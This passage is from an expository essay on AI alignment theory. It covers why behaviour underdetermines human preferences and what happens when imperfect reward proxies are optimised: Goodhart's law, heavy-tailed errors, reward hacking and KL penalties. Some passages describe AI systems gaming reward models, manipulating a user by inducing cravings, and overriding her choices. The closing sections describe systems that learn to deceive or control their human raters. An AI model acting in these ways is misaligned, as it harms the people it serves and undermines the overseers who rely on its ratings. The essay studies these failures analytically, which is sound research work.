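The exact negative of the true reward is also hard to exclude. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R), or back, takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity.

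Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function still allows the function that is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one that treats Alice as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

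### What the proofs leave to argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching between any two languages changes it by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable explanation of Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those that can briefly express the steps for building the degenerate pairs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but the proof relies heavily on this definition.

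The proofs also establish less than the title of the paper suggests. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so one that is 10 bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely. An explanation within 400 bits of the simplest could therefore be practically impossible. The degenerate pairs win only if the reasonable pair, meaning the one that agrees with human judgements about mistakes, is more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with three arguments:

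- A reasonable pair has to record how irrational Alice is in every situation, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for wine and how far it shifts the price for chocolate. The degenerate pairs carry no such detail. According to the greedy pair, for example, she never loses anything.
- Judgements about irrationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture and within one person over time. A reasonable pair must therefore contain choices that Alice's behaviour does not determine.
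- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and they have not found one.

None of these arguments is decisive. If Alice's brain produces her behaviour by pursuing goals, the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. A degenerate pair has to contain her policy, so in that case it would also contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer. The long search is weak evidence, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either. The argument about detail is better, because a complete map of Alice's biases is extra information unless there is a simple way to compute it from her behaviour, and nobody knows of one.

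The conjecture seems likely, because brains evolved piecemeal and probably do not divide neatly into separate components for goals and planning. Someone would have to decide which of the many parts to count as goals. Even if the conjecture is false, the explanation with the negative reward still differs from the true one by only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward.

A wrong explanation with a low probability can still do harm if the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose her life is worth 10 if the assistant leaves her alone. The assistant could instead give her a craving that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1 percent probability to the explanation that the craving is what she really wants, in which case satisfying it is worth 500, and otherwise her life is worth 8. The expected value of interfering is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.9, so the assistant interferes.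 Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Alice makes mistakes, the assistant can gain by overriding her even when it is certain what she wants, because it could force her to choose better. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet account for self-determination.

### A bias that choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann allow Alice to have any planner. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer can fail even when it knows almost exactly how a person learns and chooses. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. She updates her beliefs after each result and chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means she draws a random guess at each option's success rate from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. An AI system sees her choices but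 not the results.

A user with a *static bias* perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose two recipes turn out well 80 percent and 50 percent of the time, and the user has u = 0.2 and v = 0.9. She perceives their success rates as

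0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.34

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

She comes to prefer the worse recipe. An unbiased user whose recipes really succeeded 34 and 55 percent of the time would behave the same way. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they make their first choice with the same probabilities. Whichever recipe they choose, they perceive a success with the same probability, so their beliefs match again before the next choice, and so on.

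The two users are therefore equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, so no method that relies on choices alone can tell them apart better than guessing. As a check, Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated choices, and the classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

The theorem is exact, but the preference reverses only for an unusual kind of user. Since ν = v + (u − v)μ, the order of the options reverses only when v is greater than u, meaning that she perceives failures as successes more often than she recognises real successes. In one of the simulations, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, which turned true rates of 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent into 27, 45, 51 and 36. A system could not detect this bias, but it would still recommend the right option.

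Knowledge of the world would also break the tie. In the simulations, an observer that saw the real results learned which users were biased. A kitchen assistant might get such knowledge from other people's reviews of the recipes. But this doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it assumes the user wants recipes that turn out well, a goal Biechy and colleagues build into their model.

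### Exposing a bias by intervening

Biechy and colleagues also model *confirmation bias*, in which a user who is more confident in an option is more likely to perceive its failures as successes. They prove that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. An intervention can reveal this bias, but whether choices alone can is an open question.

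The system makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row and observes whether she gives it up. Suppose she starts as if she had seen five successes and one failure, so she puts the success rate at 83 percent. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has counted five successes and 17 failures and estimates 23 percent, while a biased user who perceived all 16 as successes has counted 21 successes and one failure and estimates 95 percent. The unbiased user will usually have switched to another option. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two types as reliably as required, if the user is confident enough at the start and her bias is strong enough.

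They tested two versions of this procedure on simulated users. In one, the system also forces the user to keep taking the option. In the other, the user chooses freely, and the option fails whenever she picks it.

| | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed for 95 percent accuracy | 16 | 27 |
| Failures imposed on an unbiased user | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The theorem guaranteed only that 260 rounds of forced choice would be enough, and the test needed far fewer. But the biased users in this simulation were extreme, initially perceiving more than 99.9 percent of failures as successes by Biechy and colleagues' formula. With a weaker bias, for which the formula gives about 89 percent, the forced version took 24 rounds, while the free version had not reached the same accuracy after 600. Real people's biases are presumably weaker still.

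The test fails completely for a static bias with v = 0. A user with this bias overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so she reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user would. In the recipe example v is 0.9, so the user would mistake most forced failures for successes, which an unbiased user would never do. Intervening would therefore yield some information, but no theorem yet gives the amount.

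Biechy and colleagues consider even a diagnostic test that ruins sixteen dinners in a row too disruptive for real use. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and the system can present counter-evidence those people can verify.

A positive result on the test would be hard to interpret. If Alice keeps returning to a restaurant after several bad meals, she may be ignoring the evidence, or she may know that the usual cook is on holiday. Detecting a bias also doesn't correct it. No human users have yet taken the test.

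### Watching someone learn

Observing how a person's choices change as she finds out what she likes is a less intrusive way to gather evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before deciding she likes thrillers most. A predictor observes which films she watches but not how much she enjoys them, and what it can infer depends on how she learns.

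If she is a *no-regret learner*, her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The predictor can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice was the best one. Its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1, the largest possible loss from a single choice. In general, the predictor cannot learn more than her favourite. For example, a viewer who only ever watches thrillers has no regret whether she dislikes every other genre or likes all genres equally.

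The predictor can learn much more from a viewer who chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Suppose she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β = 1. The predictor takes the logarithm of each genre's share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms, which gives 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for documentaries. Her early experiments distort these figures, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows. The bound on the error is weaker when she has rarely chosen some genre, because the predictor has little evidence about it.

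Learning histories therefore add evidence only if the observer already knows how the person learns. Both models also assume that experience eventually corrects her. This assumption fails for the user with a static bias, who learns from every dinner but still ends up with the wrong recipe.

### Normative assumptions

The theorem applies to people as much as to computers, yet people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

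One such assumption, that people choose better when rested than when tired, would be enough to single out one explanation of Alice's dinners. It rules out the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations, on which she chooses equally well rested or tired, and the negative explanation, on which she chooses better when tired. That leaves the reasonable explanation. The assumption could still be false. Alice's choices would look the same if she really preferred ice cream but kept up appearances when she wasn't too tired.

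A weak assumption about the planner can therefore help inference considerably, as the nearly rational starting point did in Shah and colleagues' experiment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also relies on an assumption about the planner, adapting the maximum causal entropy model to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. Fixing the planner in advance makes it possible to compare candidate goals, but if a person has systematic biases, the comparison might favour the wrong goal.

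People's shared assumptions about rationality settle fewer cases than everyday agreement suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about whether the choices in the Allais paradox are mistakes. A system could reasonably rely on human judgement where people agree. Where they disagree, it would have to adopt someone's assumptions, and its estimate of Alice's utility function would partly reflect that person's views.

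Alice can also say that she regrets the ice cream. This is useful evidence, but speech is behaviour too, and a planner that ignores rewards can produce her statements as well as her food choices. The negative explanation can treat her as someone who always says the opposite of what she wants. To exclude it, an assistant has to assume that people are usually sincere, which seems much safer than assuming a complete theory of human bias. Sincerity would settle whether she wants vegetables but not exactly how much, because people's statements about their own values change with details such as the order of the questions.

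Brain data might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only with one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Her reasoning would distinguish them, since she would calculate the odds from the cards in the first case and study Bob in the second.

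To use this evidence, an observer has to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence. Steven Byrnes raised this point in an online exchange with Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that converts its state into beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would rest on normative assumptions, but these might be easier to defend than assumptions about behaviour alone, because a brain that tracks cards differs physically from one that tracks a face, even when both lead to the same bet.

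## Theorems on what happens when the approximation is optimised

Behaviour alone cannot determine what Alice wants, so an assistant acting for her will rely on an estimate that contains errors. Another group of theorems assumes that Alice has a true utility function U and the assistant has an imperfect proxy Û, and describes what happens to U as the assistant searches harder for outcomes with a high Û.

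The danger is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong if taken literally. In the simplest model, optimising a flawed measure keeps helping, however hard the system optimises it.

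### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose the assistant picks one of 1,000 recipes for Alice. Each recipe's true utility, U, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is Û = U + error, where the error is an independent draw from the same distribution. The assistant picks the recipe with the highest Û.

| Recipes to choose from | Proxy score of the pick | True utility of the pick | True utility of the best recipe |
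|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, half of the winning score is true utility and half is error, because U and the error have the same distribution. As the assistant adds recipes to the list, the average gap between the winning recipe's score and its true utility grows, and so does Alice's average regret. But the winning recipe's true utility also rises on average with each recipe added.

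This result is robust when the distributions are normal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the error depend on U. By their formula, the share of a high score that reflects true utility is the covariance of U and Û divided by the variance of Û. This share is positive whenever the proxy and true utility are positively correlated, so a developer could tell from ordinary data that optimisation would help. They call this case *benign* because the proxy becomes less informative among high scores but does no harm. In the recipe example, the correlation between Û and U is 0.71 over all recipes but only 0.25 among the top thousandth by score.

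### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If that probability falls as 1/x³, for example, doubling x reduces it only by a factor of eight. The table gives the average true utility of recipes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

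| Proxy score above | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When errors have heavy tails, nearly every recipe that scores above 100 is an ordinary recipe with an extreme error, because extreme errors are far more common than recipes of extraordinary quality. This happens because of the heavy tails rather than the errors' larger variance. If the errors were normal with the same variance, a quarter of a high score would still reflect the recipe's actual quality.

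*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the selected options falls back to that of an option picked at random. If true utility has the heavier tail, selection keeps raising it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

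The outcome can be even worse when the error depends on true utility. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility is always positive and averages 1, but the worst options tend to have the largest errors. With one choice of parameters, options that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001, so the assistant would do much better by choosing at random.

Heavy tails also defeat the usual safeguard in RLHF, the penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy. Suppose a language model's proxy scores have the same tail as in the table, so it gives an answer scoring above 1,000 about once in a billion times. Suppose a new policy gives such an answer once in 100 times and otherwise behaves as before. Those answers score 1,500 on average, so the expected score rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. A policy that gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000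 times achieves the same rise with a divergence of 0.0003. With the normally distributed scores of the first table, a rise of 15 would require a divergence of at least 56. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under heavy tails, for any expected proxy score there are policies that reach it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true utility stays near that of the reference policy.

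Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors. As developers relax the penalty, true utility grows without limit, provided that the error is independent of U and U has no upper bound. Independence is a strong condition, but it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that only recipes of middling quality (U between −1 and 1) have errors, which are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling recipes. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of true utility at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling recipes are the most likely to reach very high scores. The example still shows that the weaker condition is insufficient, since true utility would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

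Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for strings of text that Starling overrates. A policy that used the best string they found in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 points. This suggests that these reward models have light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

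Light-tailed errors do not guarantee success in practice. In experiments, true quality eventually falls as a language model moves away from its reference policy, which the theorem rules out for independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that whatever inflates an answer's score may also make the answer worse. A developer could rule out heavy tails by capping the scores, but a cap creates errors when the true stakes are extreme. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both are beyond the cap.

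### Leaving the range of the data

Errors can also do harm when they aren't random. Suppose an assistant uses x, the hours Alice exercises each week, as its proxy for how much the exercise benefits her. Her true utility is x − x²/20. She has never exercised for more than three hours a week, and over that range the correlation between the proxy and her true utility is 0.999.

| Hours per week | Proxy | True utility |
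|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 |

More exercise helps Alice up to 10 hours, which is well beyond anything in the data. At 20 hours she is no better off than with none, yet the proxy still increases with exercise. More observations of the same kind would only make the assistant more confident.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions in the table follow the summaries in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

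| Type | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting a high score also selects a high error | Drafting basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The relation between score and goal changes at the extremes | Thirty hours of exercise a week |
| Causal | Raising the score does not cause the goal to rise | Longer answers that are no more informative |
| Adversarial | Someone games the score | A restaurant that buys reviews |

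Both recipe examples are regressional, so this type can be mild or ruinous depending on the tail of the error. *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest type to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. With normal errors of equal size, the assistant should expect 2.3 from a recipe that scores 4.6, but the discount does not change which recipe it picks. The discount changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, as when one restaurant has five stars from one reviewer and its rival has 4.8 from five hundred.

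The example of answer length comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces padded answers. Gao et al. thought their models were too weak to game a proxy deliberately, and warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for models that could.

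### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when a proxy can be safe however a system optimises it. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

In one example, a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

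| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

So a proxy can sometimes leave things out safely, but small changes in the values decide whether it can.

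Even the safe proxies fail if the robot may act at random. One such proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60 percent of days, averages 0.6 by both the proxy and the true utility function. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true function, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true utility is higher.

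Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises the score on one never lowers the score on the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies in any finite environment, this is true only if the two functions rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same score. The result still holds if the system is restricted to policies that come close to the best proxy score, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. If the system has to choose from a finite list of policies, unhackable pairs with different rankings do exist.

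Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability much better than the claim about safety. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies even slightly, whereas the bound for STARC distance guarantees that a proxy close to the true function can cause only a small loss. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which a system would rarely reach while optimising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way.

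Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a looser definition of reward hacking. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and they count the result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version of this definition and describes it as less strict. Suppose Alice starts at two hours of exercise a week, with a true utility of 1.8. An assistant that pushes her to 12 hours has overshot the best amount, but she is still better off than when she started. It counts as reward hacking only if the assistant pushes her beyond 18 hours, where she is worse off than at the start. This definition seems more useful for someone deciding whether to use the assistant at all.

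### A geometric picture

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy, and each reward function defines the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, and the point can move in every direction, then some small step raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

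Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues use the same picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The available policies form a solid with flat faces. A system that optimises the proxy by steepest ascent moves in a straight line through the interior until it hits a face, then slides along the surface.

Suppose Alice has ten free hours a week for tennis and piano. An hour of tennis is worth 1 to her and an hour of piano 3, but the assistant's proxy swaps these values. Starting from zero hours of each, the assistant increases the proxy's value fastest by adding three hours of tennis for every hour of piano.

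| | Tennis | Piano | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free time runs out | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 15 |
| Proxy at its highest | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

While Alice has spare time, both activities add to her utility, so optimising even a badly wrong proxy helps her. Once the ten hours are full, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace piano with tennis, and each swap lowers her true utility by 2. The proxy's error is the same throughout, but it becomes harmful when the assistant reaches the time limit and has to make trade-offs.

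Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for early stopping from the geometry. Stopping at the right moment would save Alice 5 of the points that full optimisation loses, but it would not get her the 30 points that ten hours of piano would bring.

### Features left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies trade-offs when the proxy ignores some of what people value. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table shows what could happen when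 the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As in the tennis example, true utility rises and then falls, and here it ends below where it began. The formula for attention limits the damage, because pushing well-being below zero would use up attention again.

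In their general model there need be no floor. They prove that optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually drives true utility as low as one likes, under these conditions:

- True utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of a limited resource, so that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another.
- Any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.
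- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
- The system keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility than the one before. Suppose the levels of two attributes can sum to at most 2, and an attribute at level s contributes −e⁻ˢ to true utility. With both attributes at 1, utility is about −0.7. If the system raises the attribute in its proxy to 5 and lets the other fall to −3, utility is about −20. At 10 and −8, it is about −3,000.

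The model describes a hand-written metric better than it describes a learned reward model. A network that processes whole answers does not exclude any attribute by design, but it may give one almost no weight if the annotators' comparisons never depended on it. The assumption of complete optimisation also matters, since the recommender was doing good until midway through the optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two ways to stop an incomplete proxy from reducing true utility. If the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. This is difficult because the system must hold constant many things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Each revision then guarantees that true utility improves over some distance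 as the state of the world changes, provided that the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. If the system can be wasteful, it might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and switching the system off at once gives the best guarantee.

### Biased feedback and the number of questions

The proxies so far are fixed, but a developer might hope to improve one by asking more questions. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a person whose feedback is biased in a share α of situations. Two worlds are possible, and they differ only in which action is truly better in those situations. Gaikwad proves that a system that asks at most n questions can lose at least

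(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ)

in one of the worlds, where γ measures how much the difference between the worlds matters and κ grows with the strength of the bias.

This bound shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If feedback is biased in 1 percent of situations and the bias shifts the answers from 50 to 60 percent, κ is 0.08. The guaranteed loss is then 11 percent of γ after 1,000 questions and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

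Read literally, the set-up supports a more pessimistic result than the theorem. People favour the truly better action 60 percent of the time in one world and 40 percent of the time in the other. But the better action in one world is the worse action in the other, so people favour the same action equally often in both, and no number of questions could tell the worlds apart. Gaikwad's proof assumes that the answers do differ between the worlds, in which case enough questions can distinguish them.

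### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies a "prohibitively large amount of information" about what people want. The result concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

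A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with terrible results for people. The danger therefore comes from pursuing the wrong goal competently. A catastrophe here means an expected result below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

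Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward function:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(T, b)

KL(T, b) = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

T is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary function, plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* p is the chance that a fully informed agent would succeed if it aimed for the outcome it is most likely to achieve.

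The reasoning is easiest to follow in their toy case, where every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0). Suppose that 1 percent of outcomes are safe and that each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer does not know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in a large share of the groups. Raising the chance that a group's top-ranked outcome is safe from 1 to 50 percent takes at least 2.3 bits of information. Information about one group does not help with the others, so 1,000 groups require at least about 2,300 bits.

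Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion billion | 2.3 billion billion bits | 290 petabytes |

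The top row requires about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small image file. Collecting them through pairwise comparisons would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each answer supplies at most one bit, but a large company could afford that. Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller only quadruples the requirement, which depends nearly entirely on attainability.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent, where an outcome is the whole future course of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not those needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits. For this part of the formula to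 reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

A better argument for a huge requirement is that any exact course of events is almost impossible to bring about, so p is far below one in a million. This argument depends heavily on the theorem's other main assumption, that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, two futures that differ by one log entry would be no more alike in value than any other two. Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value and p is the attainability of a group.

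They argue that grouping outcomes would not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. That assumption seems wrong for many of the details that increase the number of outcomes. If a million futures differ only in noise the agent cannot control, it has a one in a million chance of being able to reach any particular one, but it can be sure of reaching the group. The minimum then drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

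The theorem still clarifies the problem. The designer of a fixed objective has to make it right for every situation the agent might be able to reach, before knowing which ones it can reach. This requirement is prohibitive if there are very many such situations and knowing what people want in one is little help in predicting what they want in another. Nobody has estimated how many there are. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the result applies to systems whose parameters developers freeze after training, since these may not be maximising any objective.

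The paper's other main result, *Goldilocks' Law*, is more hopeful. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive amount of optimisation pressure that together beat the best uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy made of a little of the true reward plus a lot of independent normal noise. Among the uninformed policies that look equally good in advance, the first small shift towards those that score higher on this proxy always helps on average, in proportion to how much the policies differ in true reward. The recipe example works the same way, but the score here is much noisier. The law shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular reward model is one, or how much pressure would be too much.

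### Where the approximation has to be right

Several of these results raise the question of whether Û has to be accurate everywhere. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, begins with Yudkowsky's claim that human ratings contain systematic errors and that a system which perfectly maximised them would kill the raters. One participant asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be catastrophic rather than just lose a little value where it is wrong. The other answers that an approximation is fine if it is only slightly wrong everywhere. On this view, Goodhart's law is about generalisation, and the problem is that human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions.

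The questioner objects that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but grants that nobody can predict which situations a very capable system will create. The other participant concedes that larger errors may be harmless where both Û and U are very low.

A short calculation settles much of this. Let a* be the option that is truly best and a the option that the system chooses. The system chose a, so Û(a) is at least as high as Û(a*), and therefore

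U(a*) − U(a) ≤ [U(a*) − Û(a*)] + [Û(a) − U(a)]

Regret is at most the amount by which Û underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Errors about other options add no regret, which is why the assistant's mistaken belief that Alice hated ordinary ice cream did no harm.

Underrating an option matters only if it is the best one, and even then the system may find another nearly as good. Overrating any option can matter, because the system will choose it if the overestimate is large enough. A safe approximation can therefore be far too low for most options, but it must not be far too high for any option within the system's reach. The overestimate for thirty hours of exercise was harmless while the assistant could only suggest a walk. Greater capability brings more options within reach, so a Û that is safe for a weak system can be dangerous for a stronger one.

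The questioner also wonders whether a trillion examples of happy situations might specify the concept well enough that any remaining ambiguity would be unimportant. A system that came to prefer happy people who run as computer emulations might be acceptable, for instance, whereas one that filled the world with unconscious imitations of happy people would be horrifying. The other participant agrees that a system that really aimed at the human concept of happiness might turn out well, but expects training on ratings to produce a system that aims at the rating process. In terms of the inequality, the worrying options are then those that deceive or control the raters, because they could score as high as any honest success, however bad they were for the people concerned.

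## Experiments in which a known function stands in for the true one

The theorems show that optimising Û can lower U, but not how soon this happens when Û is a neural network fitted to comparisons. To find out, researchers would have to score a language model's answers by U throughout training, and asking people that often is expensive. They therefore take an existing reward model and treat its scores as the true utilities. This stand-in is the *gold reward model*, and the experiment has four steps:

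1. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determine which answer in each pair counts as better.
2. Researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
3. They optimise a policy against the proxy.
4. They score the policy's answers with both models as the optimisation continues.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

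### The rise and fall of the gold score

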